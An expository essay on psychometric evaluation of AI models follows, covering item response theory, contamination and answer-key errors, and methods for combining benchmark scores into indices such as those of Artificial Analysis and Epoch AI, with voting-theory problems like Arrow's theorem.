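When guessing is possible, a right answer to a harder question should count for less, not more. Li and colleagues used a three-parameter model, which adds a minimum chance c of a right answer. If c is 25%, a right answer counts for 0.97 of the question's discrimination when the AI had a 90% chance of knowing the answer, but only 0.31 when it had a 10% chance, because it probably guessed. These chances depend on the AI's ability, which the evaluator has to estimate from the other answers. The value of one right answer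 therefore depends on the other answers, so separability fails and no fixed weights will work.

Followers of Rasch reject the extra parameters. *Rating the Raters* (2026) explains that in their tradition the data have to fit the model, and a poor fit is information about the questions or the concept being measured. One of their objections is that unequal discrimination makes it unclear which of two questions is harder. Suppose two questions have difficulty 0 and discriminations of 2 and 0.5. A test-taker with ability −1 has a 12% chance on the first and a 38% chance on the second, while one with ability 1 has chances of 88% and 62%. Requiring equal discrimination makes sense for someone writing a test, who can replace questions, but is less practical for an evaluator using an existing benchmark.

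### One passage, five questions

All these models assume local independence, meaning that answers are independent given ability. This assumption fails when a test includes a testlet, which is psychometricians' term for a group of questions that share something, such as a passage. Suppose a test has five questions about one passage and five unrelated questions, and anyone who understands the passage gets all five of its questions right. Ann understands the passage and gets one other question right, for a total of 6. Ben doesn't understand the passage but gets the other five right, for a total of 5. Ann has the higher total, but if understanding the passage is about as hard as answering one of the other questions, Ben has succeeded at five things out of six and Ann at only two.

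Estimating discriminations from the data can make this worse. The answers to the five questions about the passage are correlated, so a fitted two-parameter model may treat understanding that passage as the ability and give its questions extra weight. The evaluator can instead score the five questions as a single item, or add a term to θ − b for how well each test-taker handles each passage. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) uses such a term for language models that grade students' answers, many of which respond to the same question.

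*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points out that local independence isn't about memory between items. A language model usually sees each question in a separate conversation, so it can't carry anything over from one to the next, but if it has never read about a certain treaty, it will still miss every question on it.

Li and colleagues looked for such links in five benchmarks by checking whether the errors left over after fitting were correlated between pairs of questions. The average correlation was at most 0.011, and between 0.2% and 2.1% of pairs exceeded a common warning level. These benchmarks seem to have few small clusters of linked questions, although an average near zero doesn't rule them out.

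### Two abilities in one total

Suppose half of a test is about chemistry and half about law, and all the questions have difficulty 0. One model has an ability of 2 in chemistry and −2 in law, and another has 0 in both. Each gets about half the questions right, so the Rasch model gives both an ability of 0 and predicts that each has a 50% chance of getting the next chemistry question right, but the first model's real chance is 88%. If the test were four fifths chemistry, the first model would get 73% right and the second would still get 50%.

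When there is evidence that a test measures two abilities, it is a mistake to report only one sum, but two sums can be enough. If each question depends on only one ability, the two subtotals are sufficient statistics for the two abilities. If some questions depend on both, two differently weighted sums over all the questions are sufficient, at least in the standard version of the model.

Evidence on how uneven language models are in practice comes from *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (Paquin and Jain, 2026), which analysed 1,000 open models on all 14,042 questions of the knowledge test MMLU. Paquin and Jain estimated a correlation of 0.965 between ability in science and mathematics subjects and ability in the others, and concluded that the test measures two abilities. Assuming two abilities instead of one improved predictions of held-out answers only slightly. The log score improved by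 243.6 over about 700,000 answers, which raises the probability given to each actual answer by an average of 0.035%.

Of the 50 models with the best totals, 22% were not among the 50 best at science and mathematics. Much of this is noise from using fewer questions, since ranking the models on a random set of the same number of questions displaced 14.4% of the top 50. Ranking them on random groups of whole subjects displaced 22.4%, so the science subjects were no more unusual than a random group of subjects. The total is a worse guide to certain models trained for reasoning. For instance, Qwen2-72B stood 0.88 standard deviations higher in science and mathematics than in the other subjects.

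### Questions that test memory

The evaluator also needs to know each question's difficulty, which has to be the same for every test-taker of a given ability. When it isn't, psychometricians call this differential item functioning, and translation can cause it. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) found that 21% of MMLU questions behaved differently in Spanish than in English, and 69% in Swahili. Difficulties estimated in English are therefore a poor basis for estimating a model's ability in Swahili.

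Contamination is another cause, because a question that leaked into the training data measures memory in the models trained on it. Suppose a model has a 50% chance on each of 100 questions but has memorized 20 of them. Its expected total rises from 50 to 60, which puts it ahead of a model that memorized none and gets 55. If every model memorized the same 20, the order would stay the same, but the gaps would shrink. A model that would have scored 70 would score 76, so its lead over the first model would be 16 points instead of 20.

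Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, separated memory from skill by comparing models' answers to original questions with their answers to paraphrases. They first tested the method on models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. These models scored higher on the originals than on the paraphrases, by a margin 18.7 percentage points larger than a clean version's. Models trained only on legitimate practice questions showed no such advantage. Among 47 public models, rankings on the original and paraphrased questions had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. Two of the deliberately contaminated models fell 10 and 17 places on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, so the method can detect changes in order.

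The result is reassuring about the order of those 47 models, but they come from older families such as Llama 2 and Qwen1.5. The comparison also does not detect models trained on the paraphrases. Newly written questions did detect them, and rankings by those questions correlated slightly less with the standard ranking, at 0.972. Some of that drop is probably noise from using different questions.

Faulty answer keys break the same assumption, and the Rasch model helps find them. If the Rasch model holds, stronger AI models do better on every question, so success on any question should go with a higher total. In *Fantastic Bugs*, Truong and colleagues flagged questions that violated this and similar conditions in nine benchmarks, and experts confirmed flaws in up to 84% of the flagged questions they checked. Such errors can greatly change rankings when scores are near the maximum. DeepSeek-R1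 rose from third from last to second on GSM8K after other researchers corrected the test. Flagged questions still need checking, because a sound question that draws on a different ability can also violate the conditions.

### The dispute over sum scores

Psychologists disagree about how much someone must assume about a test before adding up its answers. McNeish and Wolf (2020) argued that a sum score implies a highly constrained statistical model, in which every item reflects the trait equally well, and that researchers should justify this model as they would any other. If the model is wrong, sum scores may give biased estimates of how the trait relates to other variables.

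Widaman and Revelle (2023), in *Thinking thrice about sum scores, and then some more about measurement*, replied that using a sum requires no such assumption. If the items measure one thing, researchers can estimate how reliable the sum is even when some items reflect that thing better than others.

Under the two-parameter model, equal weights lose information when discriminations differ, but the total score can still be useful. Test-takers with higher totals have higher abilities on average, whatever the discriminations, if the questions are marked right or wrong, a single ability explains the answers, local independence holds, and a higher ability never lowers the chance of a right answer. These assumptions are much weaker than the Rasch model's, and they are enough for ranking test-takers, though some pairs may be ranked in the wrong order.

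In *Practical Implications of Sum Scores Being Psychometrics' Greatest Accomplishment*, McNeish (2025) has no major disagreement with this kind of mathematical defence, but doubts that it will improve practice. The defence still requires researchers to check that a model with a single ability fits their data, and McNeish thinks many won't. The same worry applies to AI evaluation, where most benchmark reports give an average without this check.

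### How well do ability models predict answers?

A good ability model should predict answers it wasn't fitted to. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) fitted the Rasch model to four fifths of the answers of 172 language models on 22 datasets, then predicted the rest. With one ability per language model, the AUROC of these predictions was 0.83 (0.5 is chance). Using a separate ability for each dataset raised it to 0.87. Adding discrimination or guessing parameters didn't help, probably because 172 language models were too few to estimate them.

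An AUROC of 0.83 is weaker evidence for a single ability than it seems, because much of the predictive power came from knowing how hard each question was, and even a prediction that ignores differences between language models can use that information. The improvement from 0.83 to 0.87 is better evidence about abilities, and it suggests that models have somewhat different strengths on different datasets.

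Predicting answers to new questions is harder. Shang, Tang and He (2026), in *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions*, combined several abilities with a numerical representation of each question's text. Their method predicted well on new questions from a dataset it had been fitted to. On other datasets, it was often close to chance at predicting which questions a given model would fail. They reported the 90th percentile of their results, so typical results would be worse. *Beyond Scores* (2026) predicted better across datasets, with AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.81, but all the datasets in that test were about mathematics. Estimated abilities seem to help predict answers mainly when the new questions are similar to the old ones.

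Which wrong option a model chooses can also be informative about its ability. *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (2026) estimated ability from the specific options models chose, right or wrong. The resulting ranking correlated at 0.920 with people's preferences between models on the Arena website, compared with 0.866 for plain accuracy. In the standard model for such data, each option has a fixed weight, and the sum of the chosen options' weights contains all the information about ability in the answers. The improvement therefore comes from scoring each item better, and the total can still be a sum.

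### Tests that adapt to the model

Ability estimates also let an evaluator choose questions for each AI model. In the two-parameter model, a question's information about ability is a²P(1 − P), which is greatest when the AI model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. An adaptive test starts with a question of medium difficulty, updates the estimate after each answer and then picks the most informative question left.

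In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) tried this on six language models at many stages of training, with question properties estimated from 102 other models. They used a model's results on one benchmark to predict its rank on another that tests the same capability. The table shows how many places off the predicted rank was, on average.

| Questions per benchmark | Random questions, plain accuracy | Random questions, ability estimate | Adaptive questions, ability estimate |
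|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| 50 | 15.2 | 11.1 | 8.8 |
| 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |

Replacing accuracy with an ability estimate reduces the error by about six places with ten questions, but by less than one with 500. The plain average is therefore a reasonable choice for a long test, and the case for weighting is strongest when testing is so expensive that the evaluator can use only a few questions. Hofmann and colleagues also tried models with several abilities, which did worse.

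Li and colleagues used answers from more than 3,000 models. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, 41 questions gave nearly the same ability estimates as all 5,600 they had kept. Ability and plain accuracy had a correlation of 0.99 on GSM8K and 0.96 on HellaSwag, but ranking models by ability instead of accuracy moved 23% of them by more than ten places on GSM8K and 31% on HellaSwag.

Ten places is a small move among thousands of models. Paquin and Jain found that near-identical copies of the same model could be up to 11 places apart among 1,000. But the new order isn't just noise. Li and colleagues split each benchmark in half at random and found that the two halves agreed better when models were ranked by ability than by accuracy. On WinoGrande, the correlation between halves was 0.981 for ability and 0.943 for accuracy. The difference was much larger between MMLU's college and high school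 chemistry tests, where the correlation was 0.904 for ability and 0.439 for accuracy. These tests are short, so a few uninformative questions can greatly distort an average.

### Test-takers that are not people

The mathematics of item response theory doesn't require test-takers to be human. Language models are convenient subjects in some ways, since they don't get tired and each can answer every question. Whether the theory fits them depends on the pattern of their answers. Li and colleagues found an acceptable or good statistical fit on all five of their benchmarks. The question properties they estimated also worked fairly well for a family of models left out of the fitting. The average error in reconstructed accuracy rose from about 3 percentage points to about 4.5, and it was similar for models released later.

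Tests of attitudes and personality have transferred less well. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) recounts that language models tended to agree both with statements and with their opposites on a standard personality questionnaire. Their answers could look consistent by the usual measure even when they lacked the structure of people's answers. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) warns that, for language models, nobody has established several of the assumptions behind such tests. Ability tests are less exposed to this problem because they have an answer key, but consistent answers to them may also lack the structure found in people's answers.

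A collection of language models also differs from a sample of people. Only 869 of Paquin and Jain's 1,000 models were distinct, and they covered 50 combinations of family and size. The estimated item difficulties may therefore reflect the characteristics of a few model families.

Their models also ranged from 3.2 million to more than 180 billion parameters, and larger models tend to be better at everything. That alone can make two abilities look like one. Suppose each ability is the sum of a shared general level, which varies across models with a standard deviation of 1, and a part specific to that ability, with a standard deviation of 0.19. The correlation between the abilities is then 0.965, as in Paquin and Jain's data. Among leading models, if the general level had a standard deviation of only 0.2, the correlation would be about 0.52. A single total could therefore rank the whole population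 well but be a poor way to choose between the two best models.

Calibrating difficulty is also a problem for the best models. Hofmann and colleagues point out that questions all get the same maximum difficulty if none of the models used to estimate difficulty could answer them. A new model that is better than all of those models will soon face only these questions, and their difficulty estimates won't show which are harder. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) found that many benchmarks already lacked questions hard enough for strong models. Evaluators who want ability estimates for the newest models therefore have to keep adding harder questions and re-estimating the questions' properties with answers from those models.

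## Combining several benchmarks into one number

Evaluators who write harder questions usually publish them as new benchmarks, so someone choosing between two models may face dozens of scores. Several organizations combine these scores into a single index. Each benchmark is then an item in the index, as each question is in a benchmark. An index is additive if it is a weighted sum of benchmark scores. Benchmark scores are harder to add than question scores because their units differ. One benchmark may report a percentage, another a rating from head-to-head contests and a third a time in seconds.

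### What the public indices do

The best-known index is probably the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, the company behind AA-Omniscience. It is a weighted arithmetic mean. Version 5.0.1 (November 2026) combines nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

| Category | Evaluations and their weights in the index |
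|---|---|
| Knowledge work (25%) | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench-AA 5%, GDP.pdf 5% |
| Coding (25%) | FrontierCode 15%, Terminal-Bench 10% |
| Science (25%) | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, CritPt 10% |
| General (25%) | AA-Omniscience 15%, HLE-Diamond 10% |

These weights have little to do with the number of questions. CritPt's 40 physics problems and HLE-Diamond's 1,000 questions each make up 10% of the index, so one CritPt problem counts as much as 25 HLE-Diamond questions.

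Some of the evaluations limit how much success on one part of a task can make up for failure on another. On AutomationBench-AA, an agent that breaks a rule scores zero on that task, whatever else it achieved. But in the combined score, gains on other evaluations can make up for any loss on one.

AA-Omniscience enters the index as two components, accuracy (10%) and 1 minus the hallucination rate (5%). The hallucination rate can rise when a model learns something, so learning can lower the index. Suppose a model gets 80% of the questions right, gets 10% wrong and leaves 10% blank. If it learns the answers to half of the blanks, its higher accuracy adds 0.5 points to the index, but its hallucination rate rises from 50% to 67%, which subtracts 0.8. Claude Fable 5.1, with about 68% right and 22% wrong, is close to the point where correctly answering a question it had left blank would not change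 the index. The problem comes from including a component that isn't additive over answers, not from taking a weighted sum.

The index also changes often. Artificial Analysis released versions 4.0, 4.1, 4.2, 4.3 and 5.0 between January and October 2026, each with different tests or weights. The top score fell from 73 to 50 when version 4.0 came out, The Decoder reported, because the new tests were harder. Scores from different versions are therefore not comparable.

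The research group Epoch AI fits a statistical model instead of averaging benchmark scores. According to its *Overview*, its Capabilities Index uses 41 benchmarks to place AI models on one scale, and the models need not all have been tested on the same benchmarks.

Stanford began HELM in 2022 to test models in many scenarios and to measure calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency as well as accuracy (Liang, Mai and colleagues, *HELM Lite*, 2023). To rank models across scenarios, HELM used the mean win rate, which is the average share of other models that a model beats. It has also used plain averages, for example on Stanford CRFM's Arabic leaderboard. HELM will add no new evaluations to its leaderboards after June 1, 2026, according to its *Maintenance Mode Policy*.

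Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard gave each benchmark equal weight in its average, regardless of how many questions it had. When a user complained in *Average Column* that this was statistically invalid, the leaderboard's team replied that it wanted to average over capabilities and saw each task as one block. This weighting is defensible, but it makes the choice of blocks important. After Hugging Face replaced the tests, some models moved as many as 59 places in the ranking, according to *Challenging Human-Level Models*.

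### Averages of scores

Suppose model A scores 90 and 30 on two benchmarks, and model B scores 58 on both. A has the higher arithmetic mean, 60 against 58, but B has the higher geometric mean, 58 against about 52 (√(90 × 30)). An extra point on either benchmark raises the arithmetic mean by the same amount, whereas the geometric mean depends on percentage gains. Raising A's weak score by 10%, from 30 to 33, therefore increases its geometric mean as much as raising its strong score by 10%, from 90 to 99.

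The geometric mean has the advantage that a benchmark's unit doesn't affect the ranking. Suppose the second benchmark is marked out of 200 instead of 100. A now has 90 and 60, and B has 58 and 116. B overtakes A on the arithmetic mean, 87 to 75. Both geometric means grow by a factor of √2, so B stays ahead by the same proportion.

A ranking by geometric mean does depend on what counts as zero, though. Suppose model A scores 90 and 40 on two benchmarks, and model B scores 58 on both. A's geometric mean is 60, ahead of B's 58. If both benchmarks are multiple-choice tests on which guessing earns 25, the evaluator might rescale the scores so that guessing earns 0 and a perfect score is still 100. A's scores become 87 and 20, with a geometric mean of 42, and B's become 44 and 44, which puts B ahead. The arithmetic mean keeps A ahead either way, because the adjustment is the same on both benchmarks.

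Counting errors instead of right answers can also reverse a geometric ranking. In the original example, A makes 10 and 70 errors per hundred questions and B makes 42 and 42. The geometric mean of the errors is about 26 for A and 42 for B, so A wins because fewer errors are better. An evaluator who chooses the geometric mean to penalize uneven models has to apply it to right answers.

A standardized mean puts benchmarks on a common scale by subtracting the average score of all the models on each benchmark and dividing by the standard deviation of their scores. This gives extra weight to benchmarks on which the models score alike, and the weights change when the list of models changes. A leads B by 32 points on the first benchmark and trails by 28 on the second, so A has the higher standardized mean when 32/s₁ is greater than 28/s₂, where s₁ and s₂ are the benchmarks' standard deviations. If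 A and B are the only models, s₁ is 16 and s₂ is 14, so they tie. Adding a model that scores 20 and 30 changes the standard deviations to about 29 and 13, which puts B ahead. Adding one that scores 90 and 0 instead changes them to about 15 and 24, which puts A ahead.

### A losing model that changes the winner

Win rates avoid the problem of units by ignoring how far apart the scores are. But they too can make the order of two models depend on a third. Suppose A beats B on three of five benchmarks and B beats A on the other two. Then model C is added, and it comes last on the first three benchmarks and between B and A on the other two. A's win rate stays at 60%, but B's rises from 40% to 70%, which puts B ahead of A.

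| | Place on benchmarks 1–3 | Place on benchmarks 4–5 | Win rate before C | Win rate after C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st | 3rd | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 2nd | 1st | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| C | 3rd | 2nd | – | 0.2 |

A and B have not changed, and C is worse than B on every benchmark. Adding C raises B's score because B now beats one of its two rivals on each of the first three benchmarks, where it previously beat none. A gains nothing on the last two, because C beats it there. B's developer could therefore move B above A by releasing a weaker model with results like C's.

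In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) found real cases in HELM's MMLU results where adding a model reversed the order of two others. They note that mean win rate produces the same ranking as the Borda count, a voting rule from 1781 that awards points by rank. On questions about world history, they ranked 15 models by their average place on accuracy, speed and length of output, and Claude 3 Opus was ahead of GPT-3.5. When they added a Llama 2 model that was less accurate than all 15, GPT-3.5 moved ahead of Claude. Llama 2 was faster than Claude but slower than GPT-3.5, so it pushed Claude down a place on speed and left GPT-3.5 where it was. They found such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects.

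### Arrow's theorem

Comparing models two at a time would prevent C from affecting the order of A and B. An evaluator could rank one model above another whenever it does better on more of the benchmarks or measures. But the resulting rankings may form a cycle, such as A above B, B above C and C above A. Gordienko and colleagues found a cycle on MMLU's formal logic questions.

| Measure | Best | Middle | Worst |
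|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 (65%) | Qwen1.5 (49%) | GPT-3.5 (40%) |
| Time in seconds | Qwen1.5 (0.32) | GPT-3.5 (0.41) | GPT-4 (0.49) |
| Length in bytes | GPT-3.5 (1.00) | GPT-4 (1.17) | Qwen1.5 (2.00) |

GPT-4 beats Qwen on accuracy and length, Qwen beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. Gordienko and colleagues searched combinations of three measures and found a cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. This shows that cycles are easy to find, but not that a sensible evaluator would meet one. In the cycle above, for example, GPT-3.5 gets a full vote against GPT-4 because its answers are shorter by a sixth of a byte.

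The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no rule for combining rankings avoids every problem of this kind. With at least three models and at least two benchmarks, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of rankings.
- It always produces a complete ranking without cycles.
- No single benchmark decides every comparison regardless of the others.
- If every benchmark puts A above B, so does the combined ranking.
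- The order of A and B depends only on how each benchmark orders those two models.

The last condition is called independence of irrelevant alternatives. It prevents C from affecting the order of A and B, but it also prevents the rule from using the size of A's lead. Suppose A's scores fall from 90 and 30 to 70 and 30, while B stays at 58 and 58. A still wins on one benchmark and loses on the other, so under Arrow's condition their combined order can't change. The arithmetic mean reverses their order, because A's mean falls from 60 to 50 while B's stays at 58. Each method in this section gives up at least one condition.

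| Method | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| Mean win rate | The order of A and B can depend on C |
| Majority of benchmarks, two models at a time | Cycles can occur |
| Ranking by one chosen benchmark | That benchmark decides everything |
| Arithmetic or geometric mean | The order of A and B depends on the size of the gaps as well as on who leads |
| Standardized mean or fitted scale | It depends on the size of the gaps, and can also depend on C |

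The requirement to ignore the size of the gaps is easy to give up if gaps on different benchmarks can be compared. An evaluator who knows that ten points in coding are worth as much to her as ten in chemistry can add the scores, and C then has no effect on the order of A and B. Arrow's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies only to rules that use rankings alone.

But having numbers instead of ranks isn't enough to escape Arrow's theorem. The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that the impossibility returns if the ranking must stay the same whenever someone changes the unit and zero point of one benchmark. The arithmetic mean doesn't meet this requirement, as the benchmark marked out of 200 shows. It escapes the theorem only because someone has decided what a point on each benchmark is worth. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024) points out that this information may not exist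 when criteria have different scales or tests differ in difficulty. An alternative is to give up the complete ranking and put A above B only when A is at least as good on every benchmark and better on one. Scores of 90 and 30 are then unranked against scores of 58 and 58, which is reasonable for someone who doesn't know which benchmark matters more.

### Voting theory applied to benchmarks

Gordienko and colleagues argue that benchmarks need not work for every combination of rankings, because real measures follow patterns. Suppose we can line up the models, perhaps from smallest to largest, so that the scores on each measure peak at one model and fall steadily on either side of it. Speed might peak at the smallest model and accuracy at the largest. Of any three models in this line, the middle one is never the worst on any measure. That rules out the cycle above, where each model came last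 once. Majority comparisons then produce a consistent ranking, and adding C can't change the order of A and B.

They checked every combination of 83 sets of models and 42 sets of measures. In 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations, or 41%, the rankings had the required pattern in all 57 subjects. An evaluator can run the same check before relying on majority comparisons, but can't assume that her models and measures will pass.

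In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) treat models as candidates and tasks as voters. They distinguish cardinal benchmarks, which combine scores, from ordinal ones, which combine rankings. They measure a benchmark's diversity by how much the ranking of models differs from task to task, and its sensitivity by how much the overall ranking responds to changes that shouldn't affect it. These include adding weak models and making certain changes to a metric, according to *BenchBench* (Social Foundations of Computation, 2024), the project's software. The Social Foundations project page reports that, across seven cardinal and eleven ordinal benchmarks, the more diverse benchmarks were also more sensitive.

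Some trade-off of this kind is unavoidable. Any reasonable rule will preserve an order that holds on every task, but when the order differs between tasks, the result has to depend on how much each task counts. For ordinal benchmarks, the sensitivity is a defect, since a weak model's results are not evidence about how two stronger models compare. For cardinal benchmarks, it's less clear that the changes are irrelevant. Adding a weak model doesn't affect the other models' averages, but stretching one task's scale does, which amounts to giving that task more weight. If a small change in weights reverses the order of two models, the data aren't enough to determine which is better overall, and a more stable formula would only hide that uncertainty.

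The rule for combining benchmarks also affects what developers gain from training on test data. *How Hard is it to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) compares such training to bribing voters to rank a candidate higher. Under an arithmetic mean of ten benchmarks, raising one score by five points always adds half a point to the mean. Under win rates, the same increase might move a model past twenty close rivals or none, so a developer would do best to train on benchmarks where rival models' scores are close together.

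### Fitted scales and the split benchmark

Comparing models by their average score requires a score for every model on every benchmark. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which Epoch AI wrote with researchers from Google DeepMind, covers 179 models and 38 benchmarks, but only 1,324 of the 6,802 possible scores, about a fifth, were available. Averaging whatever scores each model had would favour models tested on easier benchmarks.

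The paper instead applies the two-parameter model of item response theory to whole benchmarks. Each AI model has a capability C (the theory's "ability"), and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α (the theory's "discrimination"). Fitting the model means finding the values of C, D and α that minimize the sum of squared differences between predicted and actual scores. Two AI models that were never run on the same benchmark can then be compared through other AI models that share benchmarks with both.

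The current index uses a Bayesian version, which gives each model a range of plausible values. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the scale is fixed by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Two of the benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model at 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 140 should score 39% and 25%. In an average, 72% counts as a better result than 59%, but on the fitted scale both scores indicate the same capability.

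Unlike with fixed weights, a model's index may shift under this method even if its own scores stay the same, because every new result can change the estimated difficulties and slopes. Epoch AI acknowledges this in its *FAQ*. Artificial Analysis has a similar problem with AA-Briefcase, whose ratings come from comparisons between models, so it freezes each model's rating when the model joins the index. Later arrivals then can't change the rating, but it still depends on which models were available for comparison at the time.

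Splitting a benchmark in two roughly doubles its weight, as the paper acknowledges. Suppose two benchmarks each have a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 0, and a model scores 80% on the first and 50% on the second. If we hold the slopes and difficulties fixed, the best-fitting capability is ln(0.65/0.35), or 0.62, which predicts 65% on both. If we then split the first benchmark into halves and the model scores 80% on each, the best fit predicts 70%, the average of 80, 80 and 50. The estimated capability rises to 0.85, even though the model has answered no new questions.

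This happens because the fit counts each benchmark as separate evidence, although the two halves together contain the same evidence as the original. The Bayesian version probably behaves similarly, since it also takes one score per benchmark and treats the scores as independent once capability is known. Accuracy-first philosophers face the same problem when deciding how to list beliefs, but here a publisher can cause it by accident. The paper suggests fitting the model to individual questions instead. Splitting a benchmark would then make no difference, but a benchmark with 16,000 questions would far outweigh one with 100 unless the fit allowed for related questions.

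Fixed category weights only partly solve this. If Artificial Analysis split Terminal-Bench in two, it could divide the 10% weight between the halves. But someone still has to choose the categories. Artificial Analysis counts Terminal-Bench as coding and Terminal-Bench-Science as science, so two benchmarks whose tasks an agent carries out through a computer terminal together make up a quarter of the index.

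### When one topic dominates a benchmark

A single benchmark also has hidden weights, because topics with more questions count for more. Suppose a biology test has 80 questions on microbes, 10 on animals and 10 on plants, and a model correctly answers 90% of the microbe questions and 50% of the questions on each of the other topics. It scores 82% overall, but would score about 63% if the three topics counted equally.

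Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, propose a measure called Harmony to warn of this. They first group questions on which a model makes similar predictions. Let w_i be the share of questions in group i, a_i the model's accuracy there and μ its overall accuracy. Each group gets a mass

p_i ∝ w_i · exp(−((a_i − μ)/b)²)

where the masses add up to 1 and b depends on how much accuracy typically varies between groups. A group therefore has a small mass if it contains few questions or if its accuracy is far from the average. With k groups, Harmony is

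H = −(Σ p_i ln p_i) / ln k

H is 1 when the masses are equal and close to 0 when one group has nearly all the mass. Uzunoğlu and colleagues calculated it for 36 models on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks. They then removed very similar questions, taking more from benchmarks with low Harmony. Accuracies stayed fairly stable on BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions, but shifted substantially on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions, often by more than chance would explain.

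The experiment shows that some published averages depend heavily on which topics have the most questions, but not that the rebalanced averages are better. If most of doctors' questions concern one topic, a test dominated by that topic may predict their experience well. The objection is to the choice of items and the resulting weights, not to summing, since the rebalanced score is also a sum.

Harmony is hard to interpret. Suppose a model has the same accuracy on three topics, but one topic contains 90% of the questions and the others 5% each. The average equals the accuracy on every topic, yet H is only 0.36, because the formula also penalizes unequal group sizes. H can also miss large differences. With three topics of equal size, accuracies of 75%, 80% and 85% give an H of 0.98, and so do accuracies of 60%, 80% and 100%, because b grows with the spread. Uzunoğlu and colleagues intend H to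 describe how performance is distributed, not how large the differences are. They prefer it to a list of topic scores because it is compact and easy to compare, but someone deciding whether to trust a model on plants would learn more from the list.

### One number or a profile?

The main argument for a single number is that models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, with 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different ones. A combined scale also predicts results outside the benchmarks used to build it. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the combined capability score explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of models' time horizons, meaning the length of task they can complete at a given success rate. Single benchmarks explained a median of 62%. A few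 explained more than the combined score, but they had results for at most 13 models. It is hard to follow progress over many years without a fitted scale, because old tests become too easy and new ones replace them.

If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, two benchmarks with a correlation of 0.73 will still rank two randomly chosen models in opposite orders about 23% of the time. They will disagree more often about models of similar ability, which are the ones buyers usually compare. As with the two abilities in MMLU, the benchmarks look more alike across a wide range of models than they are among the leading ones.

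In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. A single underlying dimension explained 95% of the variance in the scores, yet two pairs of very similar tasks ranked the models quite differently, with Kendall rank correlations of 0.29 and 0.24. Much of the disagreement came from differences in marking. One task might give partial credit or accept alternative names when its counterpart didn't. A profile of separate task scores would have shown the disagreement, but a reader could easily have mistaken it for a difference in skill.

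Totals can also hide differences that matter to a buyer. Mistral Large 4 has an Intelligence Index of 26.0, and Sebastian Raschka lists its category scores as 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general questions. A model with 26 in every category would have the same total but score twice as high in science and much lower in knowledge work. Epoch AI warns that highly specialized models may get a low index despite being very capable in their own field.

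Both organizations now publish scores for individual fields. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes indices for fields such as law, health and finance, with weights based on how often each capability appears in that field's work. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives separate figures for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does better on mathematics than on other tests. Epoch AI's figures can't show whether AI is improving faster at mathematics than at programming, because each is scaled to rise at the same overall pace as the general index.

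Profiles also have drawbacks. Each category score is based on fewer questions, so it is noisier than the total, and a developer can advertise whichever score looks best. Readers who need to choose one model will still have to combine the scores somehow, perhaps with weights they haven't thought about. If an index publishes its weights, readers can at least see which ones they disagree with.

An evaluator can check a ranking by combining the scores in more than one way. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian & International Open-source LLMs* (Sassella, Chizzola and colleagues, 2026) combined results both by score and by rank. EngGPT2, developed by the Italian company Engineering Ingegneria Informatica, ranked above the other Italian models both ways. When the order changes, the evaluator can report the weights at which it changes. For example, a model that scores 90 and 30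 on two benchmarks beats one that scores 58 and 58 when the first benchmark has more than 47% of the weight. Equal weights put the first model slightly ahead, but a buyer who cares even a little more about the second benchmark may do better with the second model. If one model is ahead on every benchmark, no choice of weights can reverse the order, so the single number is safe to use for that comparison.
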